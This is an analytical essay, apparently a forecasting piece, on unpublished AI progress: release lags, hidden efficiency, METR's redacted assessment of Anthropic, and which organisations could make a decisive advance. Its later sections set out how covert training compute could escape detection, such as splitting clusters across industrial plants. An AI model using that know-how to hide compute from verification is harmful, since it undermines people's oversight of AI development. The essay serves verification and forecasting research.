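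AI help is an unlikely cause of the break in February 2026, because a model released early that year used methods that researchers had mostly worked out in 2025 or before, when AI agents were much weaker. Pachocki also puts the big effect in the future, writing that an avalanche of pretraining discoveries, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. AI help could still have contributed to the later models. If it did, we would expect the loss to keep falling at the new rate or faster through 2027, whereas a backlog alone gives no reason to expect that.

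The most direct test would use a developer's internal records. These could show how many experiments its researchers run, how much compute they use to find each improvement, and whether either figure changed when they got better AI tools. METR got access to evidence about research speed at Anthropic but could publish only part of it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose where Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

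Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If we take this at face value, the company has knowledge about its own research that would help competitors and that they do not yet have. We cannot infer much about how valuable that knowledge is, because a company that is unsure will tend to remove too much. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

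METR did publish a chart that places some of Anthropic's internal models beside its public ones on a capability index. Another LessWrong writer, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. The trend line on the chart rises by 29 points a year, so

1.65 / 29 × 52 weeks ≈ 3 weeks

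A lead of three weeks is hard to reconcile with Axios's phrase "far more powerful". The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons involve different kinds of models. If, as dprkay thinks, each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model, one released and one not, the difference measures a little extra training, not the lead of a wholly new model with no public counterpart. On the same trend, a model three months ahead of the public frontier would score about seven points higher. Axios's sources also spoke some weeks after METR's assessment.

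Part of OpenAI's hidden lead may be of the smaller kind. gw guesses from labels on Pachocki's chart that the model behind one of the company's mathematical results was either GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, the public had access to much of that capability by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Any remaining advantage would come from later training or more computation per problem.

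People also disagree about why Anthropic's models started to improve faster. dprkay thinks the chart fits a substantial jump with Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus line, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Internal use of Mythos could have caused the faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests more simply that Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Each company's scores on Epoch AI's index sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

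I find this persuasive about the size of the change, since few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. In 2027, however, Anthropic's faster rate should hold steady if reinforcement learning caused the change, but keep rising if AI help did, because each better internal model should speed up work on the next. The evidence Anthropic removed might already favour one of these explanations.

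nostalgebraist's pattern also bears on how much outsiders missed. It is visible in the scores of public models alone. A forecaster with no inside information could have seen Anthropic's acceleration within months, but could not have told whether it came from a new method, more compute or AI assistance.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its pace had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

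In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements can be true because they involve different comparisons. The October report compared recent progress with the company's past trend. Kavukcuoglu was describing what contributed to recent gains, in effect comparing them with what the company would have achieved without AI. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. A company can also release models more often without improving faster over the year if each release is a smaller step.

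Where the October statement and the interview disagree, the statement deserves more weight because it rests on an index and a count of code changes. The interview gives no figures, and by the time of the interview a company with strong new models had some reason to sound as though it was accelerating. But the index is Google's own, and outsiders can't see what goes into it. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its loss figures, as OpenAI did, which would allow at least a rough comparison of the shapes of the loss curves.

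### Models that developers may never release

The gap could widen if developers keep their best research models to themselves. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the researchers with a clear view expected this to happen. Mills's account of the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that it is a real possibility, although safety is now as prominent a reason for withholding them as competition.

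Mills also describes a middle option, in which a company lets outsiders use its strongest model only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see some of what the model could do, as they did with OpenAI's manuscripts, but could not test it on AI research, where a private lead would matter most.

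## Estimating unpublished progress and correcting forecasts for it

Papers and released models show AI as it was some time ago, and forecasters can estimate how long ago. The estimate depends on how fast methods improve, how long developers keep them private and how long they hold back finished models. Researchers have roughly measured how fast methods improve, but forecasters mostly have to rely on assumptions about both delays.

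### Hidden efficiency

Suppose a developer's methods become g times as efficient each year, and the public learns about each one L years after its discovery. L is then the method lag, and the developer's advantage over someone who uses only public methods is

hidden efficiency = g^L

With g = 3 and L = 0.75 (nine months), this is about 2.3, so the developer could match a rival that used only public methods while using less than half the rival's training compute.

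| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| g, low | 2 | Assumed: bottom of the 80% range given by Epoch AI's Anson Ho |
| g, central | 3 | Measured: pretraining from 2012 to 2023 |
| g, high | 10 | Assumed: Ho's best guess |
| L, low | 6 months | Assumed: length of Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers |
| L, central | 9 months | Assumed |
| L, high | 2 years | Assumed: gw's account of OpenAI's backlog of pretraining research |

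These values give a very wide range of answers:

| | L = 6 months | L = 9 months | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **g = 2** | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4 |
| **g = 3** | 1.7 | 2.3 | 9 |
| **g = 10** | 3.2 | 5.6 | 100 |

The hundredfold figure is hard to believe for models on sale. If leaders had that advantage on top of ten times the compute, the catch-up formula from the section on copying would put followers about 15 to 20 months behind, but the measured lags are mostly four to eight months. A 2.3-fold advantage implies seven to nine months, which fits much better. This crude check cannot rule out a larger advantage in models that developers have not released.

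The formula also assumes that everything the developer uses stays private for L years, but some of the developer's progress comes from published papers. If s is the private share of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the advantage is g^(sL). With s = 0.6, the central estimate falls from 2.3 to about 1.6.

A developer whose methods are nine months ahead of public ones is less than nine months ahead in capability, because its rivals' compute is also growing. If compute grows fourfold a year and public methods improve threefold, a rival's effective compute grows twelvefold. Nine months of method progress is then worth a factor of 2.3, which a rival that started with the same compute would make up in about four months. If public methods improved tenfold a year (g = 10), catching up would take between five and six months.

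Researchers estimate g from released models, so their estimates miss any method that no released model uses. If developers have been holding back more of their best methods each year, the true g is higher than the published estimates.

### Counting unpublished techniques

The private share, s, is the hardest input to estimate. One approach is to wait until a developer or former employee describes how an older model was built. A researcher can then list the techniques, find out when the developer first used each one, and search the literature up to that date. If 6 of 15 techniques were already public, the other 9, or 60%, were unpublished.

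The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that a short list gives only a rough estimate. Even if the 15 techniques were a random sample of everything the developer used, the 95% interval for the unpublished share would run from about 36% to 80%.

They would not be a random sample, because the developer chooses what to describe. If it describes a fraction a of the techniques that were public at the time and a fraction b of those that were not, then

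true odds = observed odds × a / b

where the odds are the number of unpublished techniques divided by the number of public ones. The observed odds here are 9/6, or 1.5.

| Public techniques described (a) | Unpublished techniques described (b) | True unpublished share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 45% | 45% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 43% |

A company that still gains from its secrets will tend to be in the top row, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. A technical report written to impress other researchers may be closer to the bottom row, since its writers have little reason to list standard techniques.

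An outside reviewer with access to the developer's records could reduce this bias without revealing secrets. METR's report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer could similarly sort techniques into those it can and cannot discuss, and publish only the number in each group. Outsiders would then know the total number of techniques, not just the ones the developer chose to describe.

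Counting techniques also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major discovery. Suppose the nine unpublished techniques each make training 5% more efficient and the six public ones each make it 20% more efficient. If the gains multiply, the unpublished techniques contribute a factor of 1.55 and the public ones a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the unpublished share of the progress is 29%, although it is 60% by count. If the gains were reversed, the unpublished share of the progress would be about 85%. The hidden-efficiency formula requires the share of progress.

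Researchers also have to decide what counts as published. A paper may have proposed a technique years before a developer found that it worked in a large model. Counting the technique as published ignores what the developer learned by testing it at scale, while counting it as unpublished credits the developer with someone else's idea. It would be better to report the unpublished share of progress under both rules than to choose one.

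### How a changing release lag distorts trends

Developers also hold back finished models. If C(t) is the capability of the best model in private use at time t, and L(t) is now the release lag, the public sees

P(t) = C(t − L(t))

The slope of the public trend is then

observed slope = true slope × (1 − L′)

where L′ is the rate at which the lag is growing, in years per year. (The true slope is the private pace at the earlier date, t − L, which makes no difference if progress is steady.)

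Suppose private capability rises by 14 points a year on an index:

| Release lag over one year | L′ | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 0 | 14 points a year |
| Grows from 3 to 9 months | 0.5 | 7 points a year |
| Grows by 12 months, because nobody releases a better model | 1 | 0 |
| Shrinks from 9 to 3 months | −0.5 | 21 points a year |

A constant lag moves the line to the right without changing its slope, so a forecaster can still measure the pace of progress correctly. A growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. In the second row, the public sees a year of progress at half speed. If the developer then releases its latest model after only three months, the public index rises by 7 points at once, although private progress has been steady.

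This is a disclosure jump, in which public capability rises suddenly because the lag shrinks. In a true jump, private capability rises suddenly. After a disclosure jump, a forecaster should return to the old trend, because the release has only made up for the earlier slowdown. After a true jump, the forecaster should expect future models to stay above the old trend, and consider whether the method behind the jump will also make later progress faster.

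Disclosure can raise the index by only a limited amount, because the lag cannot fall below zero. If the lag was six months and the index rises by 14 points a year, disclosure can add at most 7 points. A larger departure from the trend must come from a true jump or a measurement error. The test's accuracy depends on the estimate of the earlier lag, but the test does not require knowing how the developer trained the model.

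For a single benchmark, forecasters should correct for the lag in log-odds rather than percentage points. If the log-odds rise by 1.5 a year and the best public model scores 80%, a model six months ahead should score about 89%.

### The acceleration of 2024

Most published trends date models by their release. For example, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. A shrinking delay between a model's development and its release could therefore, in principle, explain an apparent acceleration.

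In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

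Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted everything that came later, then added one more observation and repeated this. It compared the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data. This is a good test for forecasting because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

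For three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not exactly by how much.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so either something other than these models contributed to the acceleration or the method cannot date a change to within a few months.

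A shrinking release lag cannot plausibly explain an acceleration this large. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for others. To produce that ratio by itself, the lag would have had to shrink by about 1.3 months every month (L′ ≈ −1.3), or about 28 months between September 2024 and June 2026. Developers in 2024 would then have been releasing models more than two years old. A shorter lag could still have contributed a little.

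The WeirdML result also counts against shorter release lags as the explanation for the acceleration seen on other measures. Shorter lags should speed up every measure of the same models, but a single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at WeirdML's restricted conditions. However, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

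The three measures that did accelerate cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Forecasters should hesitate to assume the same pace for tasks such as judging the quality of an argument.

Techkoll reports a break in OpenAI's loss data that does not appear in the capability indexes. If OpenAI had simply begun to release models sooner, both its loss and its capability scores should have improved faster. Release lag is therefore a poor explanation for the discrepancy.

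### Anthropic's acceleration and the Mythos jump

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance had probably caused much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a single step up at Mythos, with no other change of pace, no longer fits once internal models are included. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue for it. He puts the new estimate at about 1.9, compared with about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

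If a growing release lag caused that whole difference, then 1.7 = 1.9 × (1 − L′), and the lag was growing by five or six weeks a year. Some of the difference may come from more recent data. Either way, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

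The choice of curve affects the estimated speed-up about as much as the hidden models do. dprkay fits a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, which gives a speed-up of 1.63, or 1.69 if the faster pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough that the apparent change of slope could be noise.

The jump itself is disputed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats Mythos Preview, the first model in the family, as a sudden advance of that size. Faster disclosure alone could explain the jump only if the release lag had shrunk by more than six months. The article considers other causes. Mythos may have used more compute than the trend suggests, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

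In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports unofficial outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. These estimates suggest that part of the jump came from the choice of index, so a forecaster who raised the public trend by the full eight months would probably have overcorrected.

Multiplying OpenAI's acceleration by Anthropic's would also be a mistake, because Anthropic was catching up with a frontier that OpenAI's acceleration had already moved. As nostalgebraist points out, the industry frontier is not now four times as fast as it was originally.

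### Surprises without a new model

New information can also change forecasts sharply when no developer has released anything. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI research would soon be fully automated, because AI was already much better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He came to think it only moderately more likely that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it.

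His forecast changed on the day of the report, but Anthropic's progress had happened over the previous year. Mowshowitz argues that people who made large updates should have expected such news, because insiders had been warning about it and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. This criticism is somewhat unfair, since companies have commercial reasons to talk up their progress and METR had access that outsiders lacked. But if disclosures keep surprising a forecaster in the same direction, the forecaster has been leaving out progress that could have been estimated in advance.

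Small corrections can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for "dramatic acceleration": progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed this threshold. An estimate of 1.7 or 1.9 falls just short of it, and a slightly growing lag would be enough to move a public estimate across it.

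### Time horizons

Time horizons are convenient for forecasts because they have grown roughly exponentially. A model L years ahead of the public frontier has a horizon 2^(L/d) times as long, where d is the doubling time in years. If the horizon doubles every six months, a model six months ahead can do tasks twice as long.

This conversion is less reliable at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a single exponential through both ranges will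 mistake part of the scale's unevenness for a change in the pace of progress.

The levels of METR's time horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

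A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a surprise. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5.

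The old trend predicted about six and a half hours for that date. For faster release alone to explain the 12-hour estimate, Anthropic would have had to shorten its release lag by about six months between the two models, which is possible, but there is no evidence for it. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly, so the measurement was also consistent with no jump. Cotra was right to revise her forecast upwards, since the best estimate was well above the trend, but a single measurement this imprecise should have widened her interval more than it moved her median.

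### A worked forecast

GPT-6 Astra had the best score on Epoch AI's index in mid-September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, and the trend of 14 points a year would raise that to about 166 by September, so the trend was holding. The task is to forecast the best score in September 2027.

Someone who ignores release lags would add 14 points and get 180. To allow for them, we need separate forecasts for public and private models:

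public score = current public score + slope × (1 − change in lag)

private score = current public score + slope × (1 + current lag)

All times are in years. The private forecast depends on today's lag, because today's public score is what private models scored that long ago. Later changes in the lag don't affect this forecast, only what the public sees.

| Input | Central value | Typical error (standard deviation) | Measured or assumed |
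|---|---|---|---|
| Current public score | 166 | 2 points | Measured; error taken from the interval for Claude Fable 5 |
| Slope | 14 points a year | 3 points a year | Slope measured, error assumed |
| Current release lag | 4 months | 3 months | Assumed |
| Change in lag over the year | +2 months | 3 months | Assumed |

The lag may grow because OpenAI has said that its safety requirements could slow releases. Two months of progress are worth 2.3 points, so the public forecast falls from 180 to about 178. An error of three months is worth 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the typical error in the public forecast is

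√(2² + 3² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points

A 90% interval extends about 1.645 times this far on each side. The private forecast applies the slope over 16 months instead of 12, so its error grows from 3 points to 4.

| Forecast for September 2027 | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best public score, ignoring release lags | 180 | 174–186 |
| Best public score, allowing for a change in lag | 178 | 169–186 |
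| Best private score | 185 | 175–194 |

Correcting the public forecast mostly means widening its interval, entirely by lowering the bottom end. A forecast of what developers can do privately should instead move up as a whole by about 5 points, or four months of progress. The forecast of 180 ignores release lags, so it is slightly too high for the models customers will be able to buy and too low for the best models inside companies.

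Adding the hidden-efficiency estimate to this correction would count some progress twice, because an unreleased model already uses many of its developer's unpublished methods. Only methods that the developer has discovered but not yet used in any model would justify a further increase.

The normal distribution is a poor fit for the possibility that a company never releases its best models. But the public frontier depends on every developer. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was only 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, or about seven weeks at the current pace, so if OpenAI alone had withheld its model, the public index would have been only slightly lower. The lower end of the interval becomes much more likely if all the leading developers withhold their models at once. The effect also varies by subject. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so if Anthropic had withheld its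 model, the public frontier would have fallen more there than on the overall index.

### Which inputs matter most

In the public forecast, uncertainty about the change in release lag accounts for about half of the variance (the square of the typical error). The slope accounts for about 36% and the starting score for 16%. In the private forecast, the slope accounts for half and the current lag for 38%. These shares depend on the assumed errors, but outsiders know so little about lags that a much smaller error for them would be hard to justify.

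The slope matters far more over longer periods. In a three-year forecast, its error adds 9 points and accounts for more than 80% of the variance, while a three-month error in the lag still adds only 3.5 points. Release lags therefore matter most for forecasts of a year or so. A forecast for 2030 depends more on whether the acceleration since 2024 will continue.

The rate of improvement, g, and the method lag both add major uncertainty to estimates of hidden efficiency. Ho's full 80% range for g, from 2 to 50, contributes somewhat more than a lag range of six months to two years. Better estimates of g will help less than they appear to if they still come only from released models.

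The release lag would be much easier to measure. A developer could publish the date when its staff first used each model it releases. This would reveal little about its methods, and after a few releases outsiders could calculate L′ instead of assuming it.

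## Which kind of organisation is likeliest to make a decisive advance

A decisive advance could come from a leading developer that hides its methods, from a publishing organisation or from a group that few people watch. We can't count how often each kind has made one, because it is doubtful that any AI advance so far has been decisive. But we can guess how likely each organisation is to make one in a given year, and use those guesses to work out which would probably be first.

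### A simple race model

Suppose each organisation i has a rate of success, λᵢ, that stays the same from year to year, and that the organisations work independently. The chance that i is first is its share of the total:

P(i is first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

If every kind of organisation made decisive advances at half the rate, the expected wait for the first one would double, but each kind's chance of making it would stay the same. We can therefore compare them without knowing when the advance will come.

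If three secretive leaders each make decisive advances at a rate of 1, two publishers at rates of 0.3 and 0.2, and one unwatched group at 0.1, the rates add up to 3.6. A secretive leader then makes the advance first about 83% of the time, a publisher 14% and the unwatched group 3%. Each leader has a 28% chance, twice that of the two publishers combined.

These rates are guesses, but we can make their assumptions clearer by tying them to compute. Suppose the smaller organisations have 9%, 4% and 1% of a leader's compute, and that the rate of success grows with the square root of compute. That gives exactly 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The compute shares are plausible for Chinese developers, since Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Z.ai together more than tenfold in 2025, but probably too low for a publisher like Microsoft. More generally,

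rate = (compute as a share of a leader's)^α

where α measures how much compute matters. At α = 1, ten times the compute gives ten times the chance. At α = 0, one idea suffices and any competent group is equally likely to have it.

| Assumption | Secretive leaders | Publishers | Unwatched groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 96% | 4% | 0.3% |
| α = ½ (the example above) | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| α = ¼ | 70% | 23% | 7% |
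| α = 0 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| α = ½, with 20 unwatched groups | 55% | 9% | 36% |

The leaders have at least an even chance in all of these cases. Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains most progress at the frontier, which supports a high α, although some of their compute figures are doubtful.

The number of unwatched groups can matter as much as α and is very hard to estimate. If there are 20 of them and the advance needs only one idea, one of them has that idea first 80% of the time. To gain a decisive lead, that group must also develop the idea at scale before rivals learn of it or rediscover it.

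Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming graphics cards. In 2012 it won the field's main contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The researchers published the method, and within six months Google had bought their company. They had the idea but very little compute, so joining a company with plenty of it was the obvious next step.

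We can allow for this by multiplying each rate by the chance that an early success becomes a lasting lead. Suppose that chance is one in two for the leaders and one in ten for everyone else, because publishers disclose their methods and unwatched groups lack chips. The share of the 20 unwatched groups at α = ½ then falls from 36% to 11%. Their share therefore depends heavily on whether a small group could get enough chips unnoticed.

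### The physical footprint of a large training effort

Chips need electricity and cooling, and both are hard to hide in large quantities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW. Nearly identical buildings elsewhere on the campus had few cooling towers, so they probably held no powerful AI chips. In the images, coloured ghosts around some of the fans showed that the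 fans were turning.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's operating computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the method is much better at showing that a large site exists than at measuring its capacity.

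Construction also gives plenty of warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025.

However, Huawei was not trying to hide the site, and most AI chips are in places that nobody has mapped publicly. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites account for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

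A determined search could find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might fail below that. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4's in about a month, but one the size of GPT-4.5's would take one to four and a half years. A group could therefore train a strong model without satellites finding its chips, but it could not match the largest training runs and would have little left over for experiments, which usually need more compute than the final run.

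The group could also spread its chips over many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines a covert network of small clusters inside American industrial plants, at sites that use more than five times as much power as the cluster they hide. On that rule, a 150 MW plant could hide up to 30 MW, or about 23,000 H100s. Smaller clusters are easier to hide individually, but the network needs more of them. If a fraction f of the possible host sites contain a cluster, the number of random inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

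n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

That is about 148 inspections if 2% of the sites contain a cluster, and 36 if 8% do. Splitting each cluster into four would therefore make random inspection about four times as effective, although smaller clusters also fit into more kinds of plant. The calculation assumes a treaty that lets inspectors in, and no such treaty exists.

Chip purchases are easier to follow because so few companies make the parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million have Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A hidden group with 3% of those 3.36 million would have about 100,000 chips.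 Sales records do not rule out such a group, but satellite images would probably reveal it if the chips were all in one place.

### A stealth start-up

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known AI company without a product. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. Even its investors have had limited insight into its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises 2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

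Outsiders nevertheless know a good deal about SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company has raised $7 billion and hired over 50 people for offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The Decoder reports that Google was SSI's main chip supplier at the time.

In July 2026 SSI announced that Nvidia was investing in it. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company said (Dina, 2026). SSI expected to multiply its compute tenfold within a year. Nvidia said it had made the deal after "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" (NVIDIA, 2026).

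SSI could keep its results private for two years while it ran smaller experiments. It then showed its research to Nvidia, a supplier, so that it could scale them up, and every rival learned from the announcement that SSI thought it had found something. Outsiders still don't know what it found or how well it works. SSI needed the investment, so it had a reason to sound confident, but Nvidia invested after seeing the research, which is some evidence that the confidence was justified.

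In August an investor in SSI said the company's first language model would launch within days. Globes also reported rumours that the model can update its weights as it reads, which would let it keep learning after training. Nobody has confirmed the rumours, and no launch had been publicly reported by early December.

Other start-ups that need a lot of compute also attract attention. NVIDIA announced a deal to supply Thinking Machines Lab with at least a gigawatt of its systems, nearly eight times the power that 100,000 H100s draw. A start-up is more likely to make a decisive advance as it gets more chips, but by then others are already watching it.

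### A state project

Governments can hide a project in more ways than companies can. They don't need investors, and they can imprison people who leak. They can also generate power away from the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were underwater or otherwise hidden and whose operators had strong security.

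Keeping the staff quiet would be harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how people at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, lived on site and could not communicate with the outside world. AI researchers have well-paid alternatives and might refuse such terms. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examine what an American government project would have to protect, including its chip supply, software, electronic emissions and staff, each of which could let the secret out.

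China's main difficulty would be getting enough chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is set to produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output that year would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A secret Chinese project on the scale of the leading American companies would have to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and outsiders might notice those companies falling behind.

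An American government project could avoid building a new data centre by taking over part of a well-known one, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". Such a project would probably also use the methods and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so in the race model it belongs with the secretive leaders. It would make a secret lead easier to keep, but would hardly change which organisations are likely to get one.

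### A trading firm with its own chips

Of the three types of unwatched organisation, a trading firm has the best excuse for owning AI chips. It already uses them to analyse markets and pays for them out of its profits, as High-Flyer did before it started DeepSeek. It can also earn money from a better model by trading on the model's predictions, without giving rivals any answers to train their own models on.

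Its weakness is scale. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site's operating capacity cost $6.4 billion, well above what even the Medallion fund earns in an average year. That capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's. A firm could spend less at first by renting chips, but a cloud company would then know about them.

Such a firm also cannot count on its staff to keep quiet. In a transcript that leaked in 2026, Liang Wenfeng discussed DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, he was unusually specific. Most trading firms are far less famous than DeepSeek, so their secrets might attract fewer leakers and journalists. But a trading firm would have to recruit language-model researchers to reach the frontier, and their former colleagues would probably hear where they had gone.

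To make a decisive advance in secret, a trading firm would probably need a method that works with a few thousand chips. Such a method may exist, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains of the past decade came from changes that help most at large scale.

### The case for publishing organisations

Publishers have a strong record of producing ideas that others build on. AlexNet and the transformer, which underlies all the leading language models, both came from published papers. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind its R1 model almost a year before releasing the model. If we asked only who is likely to have the next important idea, publishers would deserve a much larger share than 14%.

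Outsiders also improve what an organisation publishes. They test a method on new problems, find mistakes and write software for it. DeepSeek could not fully explain why two of its remedies for unstable training worked, and now thousands of researchers can investigate them at no cost to the company.

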